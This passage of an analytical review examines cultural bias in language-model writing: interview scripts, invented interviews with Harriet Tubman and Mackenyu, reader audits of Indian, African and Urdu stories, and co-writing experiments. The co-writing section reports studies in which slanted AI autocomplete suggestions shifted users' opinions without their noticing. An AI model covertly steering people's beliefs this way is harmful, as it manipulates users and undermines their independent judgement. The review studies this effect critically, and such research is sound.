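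| Self-critique and rewrite | 71.7 | 80.5 | 73.8 | 97.6 | 12.7 |
| Three-part pipeline | 65.9 | 80.4 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 21.5 |

By this measure, self-critique removed more than three-quarters of the bias by making the reporter an outsider almost everywhere. The outsider share rose by 72 points for the United States and 37 points for China, and the gap shrank because the American share had the most room to rise. Llama's 89.7 percent reduction, which Wan and colleagues highlight in the abstract, came about in the same way, with the American share rising from 13 to 77 percent.

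The main exception is Mistral with the three-part pipeline. Its outsider share rose from 5 to 52 percent for the United States but fell from 89 to 76 percent for Papua New Guinea, so the gap between the two countries narrowed.

In an example from the 2026 version, GPT-4o wrote an interview with Henry, a 50-year-old American writer, that soon turned to Thanksgiving without explaining it. In its review, the model criticised the script for assuming shared knowledge and for not sounding enough like an outsider's. After two rewrites, the reporter asked Henry how he would explain Thanksgiving to somebody who didn't know it. The final script also covered differences between communities and critical views of the holiday, which would improve the interview whether or not the reporter was an outsider.

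The sample is small, and some of its starting figures are odd. Qwen's reporter sounded foreign in 19 percent of the Indian scripts in the full experiment but in 47 percent of those in the sample, a much bigger difference than random sampling should produce. Some scripts also seem to be missing, since 43.18 percent is possible with 44 scripts (19 of 44) but not with 50. These problems make the smaller differences between remedies unreliable, but they don't cast much doubt on a rise from 0 to 72 percent.

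Wan and colleagues also overstate the advantage of rewriting. They report that both rewriting pipelines outperformed the plain instructions across all the models, but in their results Llama's gap was 11.3 points with the instructions and 22.2 with the three-part pipeline, and Qwen's was 9.9 with the instructions and 19.0 with self-critique.

### Should a reporter keep the same distance everywhere?

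Wan and colleagues define the bias as an unfair tendency to adopt some cultures' perspectives by default, and they regard a consistent stance as a way to treat cultures fairly. This is reasonable, because a reader in Lusaka may never have seen a Thanksgiving dinner, and a script that leaves it unexplained treats American life as common knowledge. She may need American customs explained as much as an American reader needs Zambian ones explained. Asking Henry about Thanksgiving as carefully as one would ask Chipo about an initiation rite also reminds American readers that their own habits are part of a culture. A consistent stance is a natural remedy for markedness, in which a text labels everybody except the majority.

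The researchers also argue that a model with a home culture will favour that culture when it allocates resources, which would be an allocative harm. The experiment offers no evidence for this claim, because writing interview scripts doesn't involve allocating anything.

Equal distance is still a strange goal for an interviewer. A reporter who has flown from New York to Papua New Guinea is an outsider, and she would be dishonest if she wrote "we all remember" about a childhood in the Highlands. Her job includes asking for explanations. Even a local reporter might need them, because Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages and someone from the capital can be a stranger in a village a day's journey away. Some of the scripts counted towards the gap may therefore have been right to be written from an outsider's point of view.

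The measures also can't distinguish a good kind of equality from a bad one. The gap and the deviation would both be zero if every reporter in every country sounded like an insider, but also if every reporter sounded like a first-time visitor who found the place very unusual.

The fairness instructions reduced the measured bias by about a third, but they can make scripts less useful to people outside the United States. GPT-4o made the reporter an insider in 59 percent of the sampled Indian scripts without a remedy, and in only 7 percent with the instructions. An editor in Mumbai who wants questions for a local dancer has less use for an outsider's script, because the editor's readers don't need Diwali explained to them.

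The right stance depends on who the reporter is and who will read the interview, and the prompts specified neither. A more demanding experiment would specify both and count how often the stance fits the assignment. A Zambian reporter writing for a Lusaka newspaper, for example, should sound like an insider in Zambia and a visitor in Ohio, and an American reporter should do the reverse. If a model could write the American insider but not the Zambian one, that would be much clearer evidence of bias than a difference in the stance it takes by default. When a prompt leaves both details out, the model could ask for them or write for readers from several countries.

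The study gives good evidence that these five models assumed an American point of view unless told otherwise, but much weaker evidence that the remedies made the scripts fairer.

### When the interviewee is invented too

The judge considered only the reporter's language, although the models also wrote the answers. Chipo's account of Zambian dance is the model's idea of what a Zambian dancer would say, and an insider reporter would only make it more convincing. The simulated refugees who helped train American immigration officers raise the same problem, which is more serious when a model invents the words of a real person.

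In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published an "interview" with Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery in Maryland and led dozens of others to freedom. The answers came from Khanmigo, the nonprofit Khan Academy's learning tool, which lets users talk with dozens of simulated historical figures, as 21Ninety reported. According to Black Enterprise's *Khan Academy Is On The Wrong Side Of History And Intelligence*, many Black Twitter users were horrified. The magazine objected that the dead can't consent to the use of their names. It added that the *Post* acknowledged the simulation failed basic fact-checks, while Khan Academy stressed that it wasn't meant as a historical record.

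Lack of consent can't be the whole objection, since it would also rule out every novel and play in which Tubman speaks. A novelist, however, takes responsibility for the lines and presents them as fiction. Readers expect the words in an interview to be the speaker's own, and a pupil who questions a simulated Tubman can't easily tell which answers are based on the records. Education Week (2023) published advice that teachers should find out who built such a tool and what principles they follow. This would help teachers avoid careless developers, but even a careful developer has only a limited record of what Tubman said.

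A large record of somebody's words doesn't solve the problem either. Must Share News reported that Esquire Singapore published an invented interview on 6 March 2026 with Mackenyu, a Japanese-American actor in the Netflix series *One Piece*. He had not answered the magazine's questions in time, according to The Star's *High-profile gaffes surrounding AI use offer cautionary tale, in Singapore and beyond* (2026). The magazine disclosed that it had fed his words from earlier interviews into an AI program to create new answers. Kotaku quotes its note that the piece "was produced with Claude, Copilot, and edited by humans".

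Mackenyu had not approved the answers. InPublishing reported that in one of them, the simulated actor talked about living up to the legacy of his dead father, the actor Sonny Chiba, and that the magazine later removed that passage. The case shows that an invented answer is not the person's own, even if it comes with a disclosure or draws on genuine source material. It is poor evidence of cultural bias, because the criticism was about fabrication, not ethnic stereotypes.

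Companies can also invent the whole person. In the comic *Off Script* (2026), the cartoonist Whit Taylor recounts how the columnist Karen Attiah questioned Liv, a chatbot that Meta had presented on its social networks as a Black woman. When Attiah asked about the race and gender of Liv's creators, Liv replied that they were a team of twelve, ten of them white men. Many readers took this as an admission of who was speaking through a Black character. Meta removed Liv and similar accounts, saying that a bug had prevented people from blocking them. Liv's answer may also have been invented, since a chatbot doesn't normally have access to a list of the people who made it.

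## How often do people from a culture find its portrayal wrong?

Software that counts words can't detect that a generated interview with a Zambian dancer may sound right to a reader in Chicago but wrong to one in Lusaka. The most direct test is to have people read stories about the place they come from and mark whatever is wrong. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) did this in India with 108 readers from 71 cities, towns and villages. (The two lead authors also led the studies of national wealth and of localization in generated stories.) The readers marked 540 stories and found at least one fault in 88 percent of them, though how bad that is depends on what counts as a fault.

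### Seven kinds of fault

The researchers first held three focus groups of three people each and surveyed another 15 people individually to learn what readers object to. All 24 came from one academic institution and were about 24 years old on average. They read English stories by GPT-4 about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in their own regions. The researchers sorted the comments into 18 codes and grouped these into seven categories.

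| Category | In the story | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka | Selling meat there would violate religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding | No ordinary family could afford that |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is "a staple in every South Indian household" | Many people there prefer tea |
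| Oversimplification | A Kolkata wedding has "rangoli", the general word for floor art | The local art is "alpana" |
| Factual error | A character visits the "Guntur Uppala Kambam" market | There is no such market |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title "Phuphaji" | The word means the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | Maya goes to the temple and meets the priest, Father Thomas | A priest with that name would belong to a church |

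The categories overlap. Father Thomas is a mistake about both religion and logic, and "Phuphaji" is a mistake about both family and language. Clichés can be true, but participants disliked them because they show what outsiders know about a place. One remarked, "I would say the writer is not from India". The outsider's stance therefore appears in fiction too.

Readers can also be wrong. One participant marked a camel ride into the desert "beyond Jodhpur's edge" as a factual error, saying there is no desert there, but guidebooks commonly describe Jodhpur as the gateway to the Thar Desert.

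### What the readers marked

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues hired readers through AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Each reader was a native of the place where their stories were set and a native speaker of the language. Each received five stories, some in English and some in one of 13 Indian languages. The stories came from six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Aya 32B. For each problem they found, readers highlighted the passage, chose a category and explained what was wrong.

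All 12 prompts called for cultural content, such as a wedding, a local festival, or a tourist who stays with a family and learns its traditions. A story about a burglary in the same town would have given the model fewer chances to make cultural errors.

The readers made 2,925 marks, or 5.42 per story. About one story in eight had none, and the rest averaged about six. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56 percent more marks than stories in English. Stories in the nine languages with the least training text, which include Telugu, Marathi and Urdu, had about four times as many as those in English.

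The researchers measured these differences with Cliff's delta, which compares every story in one group with every story in the other:

δ = share of pairs where the first story has more faults − share where it has fewer

Stories in the nine Indian languages tended to have more faults than stories in English, with a δ of 0.48. If there were no ties, the Indian-language story would have more faults in 74 percent of pairs. The difference between stories set in towns of under 100,000 people and those set in cities of over a million was smaller, with a δ of 0.21, or about 60 percent of pairs. The median story set in a small town had one more fault than the median story set in a large city.

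Most of the increase in Indian languages came from language errors. Cultural inaccuracies became rarer, falling from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the middle group and 0.4 in the nine languages with the least text. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to stories mentioning fewer foods, customs and other cultural items. But the median fell by only about 11 items, and an average story has about 70, so this can't explain why inaccuracies halved. Perhaps readers who had to correct the grammar in every paragraph paid less attention to cultural details.

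Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors rose the most in stories about small towns, while logical errors showed no consistent trend with town size. One would expect this if models learn from less text about small towns than about Mumbai. The effect is small, though, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the language of the stories.

### How bad is 88 percent?

The instructions encouraged readers to mark a lot by asking them to highlight anything that felt awkward, out of place or clichéd, even if it was correct. Some of what they marked was invented, such as a traditional dance for the harvest festival Onam that doesn't exist. Other marks were complaints a local might make about any book. One reader pointed out that a temple is 216 feet tall, not 200, and another that people eat dosas for breakfast, not lunch.

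A story by an Indian novelist would be marked for such faults too, especially if she wrote about a town she hadn't lived in. The researchers didn't put any human-written stories through the same process, so nobody knows whether 5.42 faults is a lot. *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) does include a human comparison. Native speakers of Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, judged 50 samples in each language and found those by GPT-4o and Claude about as culturally relevant as those by people. Relevance is a much easier standard to meet than freedom from error, so this result is compatible with the one from India, but it is still a reason not to assume that human authors would do far better.

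The 88 percent also includes stories whose only fault was a spelling mistake. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common fault in English stories, at 0.8 per story. If they fell on the stories at random, the share with at least one would be:

1 − e^(−0.8) = 0.55

Faults usually cluster in bad stories, so the true share is probably lower. A headline figure for cultural inaccuracies in English would therefore be closer to half than to nine in ten. (Clichés, unlikely scenarios and oversimplifications would raise it again.)

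Only one person read each story. Two later studies give some idea of how much that matters by measuring how well readers agree. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), Adeeba, Khan and colleagues had four more native speakers re-mark 60 of their Urdu stories, 15 each, and got a kappa of 0.81 with the first reader. That is well above the 0.60 for the students who judged interview scripts, but it includes easy labels such as characters' names. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), Ochieng, Ali and colleagues asked 19 people from five African communities to score stories about their own communities from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stories and not from the readers, ranged from 0.81 among Hausa readers in Nigeria to 0.33 among Xichangana readers in Mozambique. The Mozambican figure is low partly because the readers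 gave nearly every story a poor score, which left little variation between stories.

Disagreements like these tend to cancel out in an average over 540 stories. They matter more in the results for a single language, because each of the 13 Indian languages had only about eight readers and one strict reader could shift the result.

### Saying nothing and saying something false

One model wrote that guests at a wedding in Odisha, in eastern India, ate pakhala, a dish of fermented rice. A reader objected that pakhala isn't typical wedding food. Bhagat and colleagues call this kind of failure "misrepresentation". They call it "no-representation" when a story lacks cultural detail, for example if it says only that the guests enjoyed a delicious meal, which could describe a wedding anywhere.

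A model can avoid false details by giving none, so a count of faults means little without a count of the details the model gave. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 list the culturally specific items in every story, such as foods, clothes, places and customs.

| Model | Faults per story | Cultural items per story | Items per sentence | Items wrong (%) | Relatability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
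| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4 | 2.7 |

Gemini used the most cultural details and got the smallest share of them wrong. Llama made slightly fewer errors per story than Gemini, but it used only about half as many details. If Llama had used as many details as Gemini at its own error rate, it would have made about 7.5 errors per story, nearly twice as many as Gemini.

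Llama's stories were probably just shorter, although every prompt asked for about 1,000 words. They had as many items per sentence as Gemini's and nearly twice as many as Gemma's, which makes the researchers' suggestion that they may be generic less likely.

The percentage of items wrong seems to count nearly every fault as a wrong cultural item, including errors of language. For Gemini, dividing faults by items gives 3.9 / 87.1, or 4.5 percent, which is exactly the published figure, and the same calculation comes close to the published figures for the other models. The percentage works for ranking the models, but it doesn't mean that 4.5 percent of Gemini's statements about Indian culture were false.

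Readers tended to rate stories with more faults as less relatable, but the correlation was only −0.27, so faults accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in ranked ratings.

Readers also can't highlight what a story leaves out. They can mark vague wording as oversimplification, but a story that never mentions the local culture might get no highlights. Talking to readers works better for finding these omissions. In focus groups held by Ochieng and colleagues, participants from across the study complained about stories with no obvious mistakes but hardly any cultural detail. A participant from the AmaXhosa community in South Africa called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Others described a story whose only connection to the Kikuyu people of Kenya was a single Kikuyu name. Software that counts cultural items would give the story credit for that name.

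### Right in a quiz, wrong in a story

A model might get a cultural detail wrong because its training data never included the right one. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' marks into quiz questions. In one story, a statue of the Manipuri hero Paona Brajabashi stood at the Polo Ground, and the reader wrote that it is at the Khongjom War Memorial. That mark became the question "Where is the statue of Paona Brajabashi located in Manipur?" A GPT model drafted the questions, and 61 people checked and corrected them. The final set has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages.

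On average, the six models answered 77 percent of the English questions and 60 percent of the others correctly. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes, at 76 and 60 percent. Guessing can't explain the English result, because guessing on the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions would yield about 22 percent even if every multiple-choice question had only two options. The researchers conclude that a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the misrepresentations, which is reasonable for English.

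It is less convincing for Indian languages, where two in five answers were wrong. Aya, which was designed to be multilingual, correctly answered only 36.5 percent of the questions based on its own mistakes in those languages. Some of these failures may reflect poor command of the language rather than a lack of cultural knowledge. Asking the same questions in English would help separate the two.

Even for English, the quiz says little about how much ignorance raises the risk of an error, because it has no questions about items that the models got right. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model uses 1,000 cultural items and gets 45 of them wrong. A quiz then shows that it knows the facts behind 35 of the 45. If it also knows the facts behind 915 of the other 955, its error rates are:

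- items it knows: 35 / 950 = 3.7 percent
- items it doesn't know: 10 / 50 = 20 percent

Ignorance would then make an error more than five times as likely, even though it accounted for fewer than a quarter of the errors. Gemini's results are weak evidence of this, since it answered 86 percent of all the English questions correctly but only 78 percent of those based on its own mistakes. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with 82 percent overall and 87 percent on the questions based on its own mistakes.

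A quiz also makes the task easier by pointing to the relevant fact. One question asks which of three dishes is not typical at Odia wedding feasts. To answer, a model has to connect the dishes with weddings, whereas a model listing food for a story can just name dishes associated with Odisha.

Other research supports the idea that models often fail to use facts they can state. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš asked 16 small models 3,000 factual questions, once individually and once in groups of five. Almost all the models did better on individual questions. Within the groups, accuracy fell from 51 percent on the first fact to 30 percent on the fifth. A 1,000-word story makes far more demands than five questions, so it may well produce more of these errors. But much of the failure in this experiment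 came from missing knowledge, since the models were more often wrong both times than right both times.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found a similar gap with units of measurement. After a hint or two, such as a mention of the French shop Fnac, models could nearly always name the user's country, but they still often gave a temperature or a price in the wrong units. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the bigger models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

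A third kind of gap appears when the prompt doesn't name the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. This can't explain the Indian errors, because every prompt named the place. Naming the place may have contributed to the clichés, however. When the researchers added the user's country to story prompts, the stories became slightly more alike, and a model acting as judge found them more stereotypical.

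None of this explains why a particular error occurs. In the case of Father Thomas, the setting may have been responsible. The story takes place in Trivandrum in Kerala, which has a large Christian population, so a Christian name may have been a likely continuation after "the priest", even though "temple" came a few words earlier. If so, the model had all the facts it needed, but the nearer word, "priest", influenced the name more than "temple", which should have determined it. Testing this would require comparing the probabilities of different names as the sentence changes, which can't be done with the quiz. Supplying more facts might not prevent such errors. Wan and colleagues tried that with interview scripts, and it didn't make GPT-4o's reporters sound more local.

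### Other countries and newer models

The African study is the closest parallel outside India. Ochieng and colleagues used 199 picture stories about living with diabetes, written by seven models including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Their readers marked what fitted their culture as well as what didn't, so they weren't looking only for faults. Of the 9,386 passages they marked, 14 percent didn't fit. With 19 readers and about 40 stories each, that is fewer than two misfits per story read, compared with more than ten details that fitted. The stories were only four short paragraphs long and mostly in English, so the misfit rate per story isn't directly comparable with 5.42.

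The models made mistakes such as putting sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories for three communities outside Zimbabwe. One story presented umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as food. Mozambican readers noticed that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Models can't yet replace such readers, because the five tested as judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the Mozambican stories 35 to 45 points higher than people did.

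A model built for one country does not necessarily write better stories about it. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), a small model tailored to Norwegian scored poorly on cultural fit when it continued Norwegian literary texts, while the much larger HyperCLOVA X, from South Korea, did well.

In November 2025, Adeeba and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek 3.1, the newest models in this line of research. Each model wrote 31 stories in Urdu set in Pakistan. As in the Indian study, language errors far outnumbered cultural ones. The most common contradictions and factual errors involved family terms, which are more specific in Urdu than in English. One story used the word for a paternal grandmother to refer to a maternal one. In a GPT-5.1 story, a rickshaw driver talked about a "gas station", where Pakistanis say "petrol pump".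 Elsewhere, a Muslim character was cremated, although Muslims bury their dead.

The researchers also object to yellow wallpaper in a Punjabi village bedroom, but this example is weaker. Some of their prompts used translated titles of English-language classics. These may have included "The Yellow Wallpaper", which could explain the detail.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 correct the language of 15 of the stories. Its corrections matched about 90 percent of the grammar and spelling errors that people had marked, but it left the cremation and the gas station in place. The researchers had asked it to correct only language and meaningless sentences, so the result doesn't show whether it would have caught the cultural mistakes if asked.

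## What do these stories do to the people who read and write them?

If a generated story has a Muslim character cremated, a reader in Lahore will probably notice the mistake, but a reader in Chicago may come away with a false belief about how Muslims treat their dead. Researchers often argue that generated stories reinforce majority views in this way. For that to happen, people must encounter the text, it must change what they believe or write, and the changes must add up across many users.

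The first link is the easiest to support, though exposure is uneven. A small group of heavy users had most of the fiction conversations in the WildChat logs, so a few people probably read a lot of generated fiction while most read little. Writing suggestions reach more people. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) cites a survey in which 44 percent of Americans said they used predictive text at least somewhat often.

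Experiments support the second link for writers, but no direct evidence shows that reading a generated story changes anyone's view of a cultural group. The third link is supported mostly by argument.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: three about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the Tab key. The others wrote unaided.

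The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers hadn't told it to favour either country.

To compare the essays, the researchers used a model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two essays with lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

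similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

Any shared assistant would probably cause some of this rise in similarity. GPT-4o supplied 53 percent of the text in the average Indian essay and 42 percent in the average American one, and essays with so much text from one source tend to resemble each other. Essays also became more alike within each country. The published significance tests make the result look more certain than it is, because they treat 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote the essays.

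A better test compares assisted essays from one country with unaided essays from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. This is some evidence of a shift towards American style, but the difference between the two figures is small, and the Indians' heavier use of suggestions could explain it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that heavier reliance is part of how such tools affect Indian users and shouldn't be adjusted for. Indian writers also saved less time with each suggestion they accepted.

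The emails give the clearest sign of a change in style, because they contain no dishes or festivals that reveal the writer's country. A classifier identified the country correctly for 83 percent of unaided emails but only 60 percent of assisted ones. Always guessing the larger group would have scored 55 percent. The difference between the groups shrank, but the test doesn't show which group's writing moved toward the other's, since an assistant with Indian habits might have lowered the score just as much. Comparing assistants with different slants would help. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) uses such a design for gender, with people writing career plans for an imaginary student without a model, with a neutral model, or with a biased one.

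Indian writers chose similar subjects with and without the model's suggestions. Three of the 24 without suggestions wrote about Christmas, as did five of the 36 with them. Without suggestions, 54 percent chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44 percent with them, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small. None of the writers kept the first celebrity the model offered. Sushi appeared in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without them.

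Descriptions of Indian subjects may have changed more. One unaided writer recalled worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows at Diwali, while an assisted writer mentioned new clothes, gifts and happiness. An unaided description of biryani specified "in Malabar style", with nutmeg and date chutney, whereas an assisted one mentioned rich flavours and aromatic rice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the assisted writers described their own culture from a Western perspective, much as the reporters in the generated interviews did.

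This part of their evidence consists of examples, and one is inconsistent. They write that the assisted essays about Diwali didn't mention bursting firecrackers, but the assisted essay they print describes people bursting fireworks.

### When suggestions shape a story

Agarwal and colleagues studied essays and emails. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write seven short stories each on a phone, continuing openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday." Of these people, 340 saw single-word suggestions from a Llama 2 model. The researchers had told the model to follow or to contradict stereotypes about gender and sexuality. The table shows the ratio of characters who fitted the stereotype to those who went against it. The stereotype was a man for the first three characters and a spouse of the opposite sex for the last two.

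| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's spouse | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's spouse | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Stereotyped suggestions made no statistically significant difference to what people wrote. Four of the five ratios did rise, and with only 74 unaided writers the study could have missed a moderate effect. But most people were writing the stereotype anyway, so the suggestions could add little. Counter-stereotyped suggestions had more effect, although people often overrode them.

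The Indian writers' work, by contrast, was less like the model's to begin with. Perhaps a model reinforces a majority view more by drawing in people who would have written something else than by strengthening it in people who already hold it. Baumler and Daumé didn't test culture, so this is only one possible way to reconcile the two studies.

Professional writers can describe what this pull feels like. Google DeepMind's *Fabula* describes an app of the same name that plans a story scene by scene and drafts the script. In three-hour sessions, 25 writers and performers tried the app with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then discussed it in groups.

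Several writers said that characters came out white unless they specified otherwise. One deliberately left out race and class and got white, middle-class characters. Another used gender-neutral terms, but the app kept producing a white man of about 40. Female characters tended to be timid or gentle, and one writer tried and failed to get an evil mother. Another wanted a sassy older woman, like the Central Asian women in the writer's own life, but got a bland one. A request for a Muslim character produced a generic Muslim name, "but then nothing else was added to the story."

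These are recollections, with no count of how often each thing happened, and the developers found the participants through personal contacts. The recollections also include successes, such as a story in which Pinocchio comes out as non-binary. Still, the developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate complaints about their own product, and the defaults match what audits of other models found.

The writers noticed these defaults and objected to them, and many said they would use the app for early ideas and then write the script themselves. This is reassuring about experienced writers, although they may have missed other defaults and so couldn't report them. Participants who called themselves novices were among those who rated the app's support for creativity highest, and they may have less practice at spotting clichés.

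### Assistants that take sides

A writer can accept a suggestion without believing it, so *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions also change beliefs. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 and were not told that the researchers had instructed it to argue for one side.

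People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. A 0.22 shift means a random person with the favourable assistant is more positive than a random unaided person about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

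The two assistants pushed opinions in opposite directions, so the presence of an assistant can't by itself explain the result. Laziness can't fully explain it either, because participants took only 11.5 percent of their sentences whole from the model, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the model's side in what they wrote. Few participants noticed the slant, and only 30 percent of those whose views the suggestions contradicted said that the suggestions were unbalanced.

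The finding has held up even though GPT-3 is long obsolete. In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and co-authors published two further experiments with more than 2,500 people, on questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't help, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

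Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the researchers attribute the shift to people adopting views they have in effect written themselves. That explanation is incomplete if people who used none of the suggested text also changed their views. Digital Watch also reports that the suggestions shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did. This matters for fiction because a parent reading a finished story aloud is more like someone reading a ready-made argument than someone writing with an assistant.

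### From political opinions to cultural groups

These experiments show that a model's text can influence people who don't notice its slant. None of them measured what people think of Nigerians or Muslims, but the effect probably isn't limited to politics. Its size is likely to differ outside politics, for several reasons.

The researchers told their models to take a side, but no developer tells a model to make Latina pupils struggle. *Reactive Writers* (2026) argues in response that any assistant has to choose which framings and examples to offer, even if nobody intends a slant. An unintended slant can be just as consistent as an assigned one. Jakesch and colleagues found that 86 percent of the full-sentence GPT-3 suggestions they checked took the assigned side. In the classroom stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, Maria was the struggling student in 97 percent of the cases where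 she had either role.

Stories also work less directly than stated opinions. A sentence that calls the death penalty unconstitutional states a position, which a reader can adopt or reject. A story about Maria's poor marks makes no claim about Latinas in general, so readers would have to generalise from her themselves, probably after many similar stories. This indirectness could weaken the effect or make the message harder to recognise and resist.

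How firmly people hold their existing views should also matter. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because opinions about it aren't very entrenched. Baumler and Daumé cite research in which counter-stereotypical examples briefly reduced people's implicit biases but seldom changed them in a lasting way. Those results concern familiar groups. Most American readers have few beliefs about Papua New Guinea, so a story full of feathers and headdresses might easily shape their view of the country.

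Experiments on decisions come closer to the question. Baumler and Daumé describe one by Wang and co-authors in which participants decided how much to bid for a rental home with advice from a biased AI. When the AI explained its advice, their bids became more biased against Black hosts. The bias disappeared once the advice stopped. An AI can therefore influence how people treat members of a racial group, at least while it is advising them.

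### Readers from the groups portrayed

In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) argue that stories like these could damage the confidence of a pupil called Maria and her sense of belonging at school, even if they don't change her opinion of Latinas. They selected the most egregious of the 150,000 classroom stories from the 2023 audit and read them closely. They didn't show the stories to any pupils, and they base their case for harm on earlier research in psychology.

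Much of the work on this question relies on stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. In a 1999 experiment that Vassel and colleagues cite, Asian-American women did better on a maths test after a reminder that they were Asian and worse after a reminder that they were women. In another, from 2006, words like "lipstick" flashed by too quickly for women to notice, and the women then said they preferred the arts to maths.

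Psychologists dispute how large and how reliable such effects are. Many of the early experiments were small. In a preregistered 2018 study, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested about 2,000 Dutch secondary pupils and found no overall effect of stereotype threat on girls' maths scores. One study can't rule out the effect, but this one makes stereotype threat a weak basis for claims about generated stories.

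Even if the effect is real, the experiments placed the reminder just before the test, whereas a pupil might read about a struggling Maria days before her exam. In the 1999 study, a flattering stereotype raised scores, but Vassel and colleagues worry that stories in which Priya is usually the star could distress Asian pupils who aren't. Both could be true, since a higher score doesn't rule out distress.

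Their other sources are more relevant because they concern how the media portray a group. Research on Native American students links missing or stereotyped portrayals to a weaker sense of belonging at school. The few classroom stories that mention Native Americans mostly treat them as a topic in history. These findings make harm plausible, but they don't show that a hundred-word story is enough to cause it. Vassel and colleagues say that the effects of erasure remain underexplored and call for research with the people who use these systems.

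### Does fiction change what readers think of a group?

Audits of generated stories often assume that the stories affect their readers. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), for example, states that stories with a narrow view of later life affect how younger readers imagine old age. It found that 594 stories by Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama often treated an older person's achievements as remarkable for their age, but this doesn't show how the stories affect readers.

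Experimental work on fiction by human authors gives the premise some support. Vezzali and co-authors (2015) had a few dozen Italian schoolchildren read and discuss passages from the Harry Potter novels over six weeks. Those who discussed passages about prejudice later had warmer attitudes towards immigrants, provided they identified with Harry. The conditions favoured an effect, because the researchers had chosen the passages for their theme and an adult guided the discussion. A forgettable bedtime story heard once is a much weaker influence.

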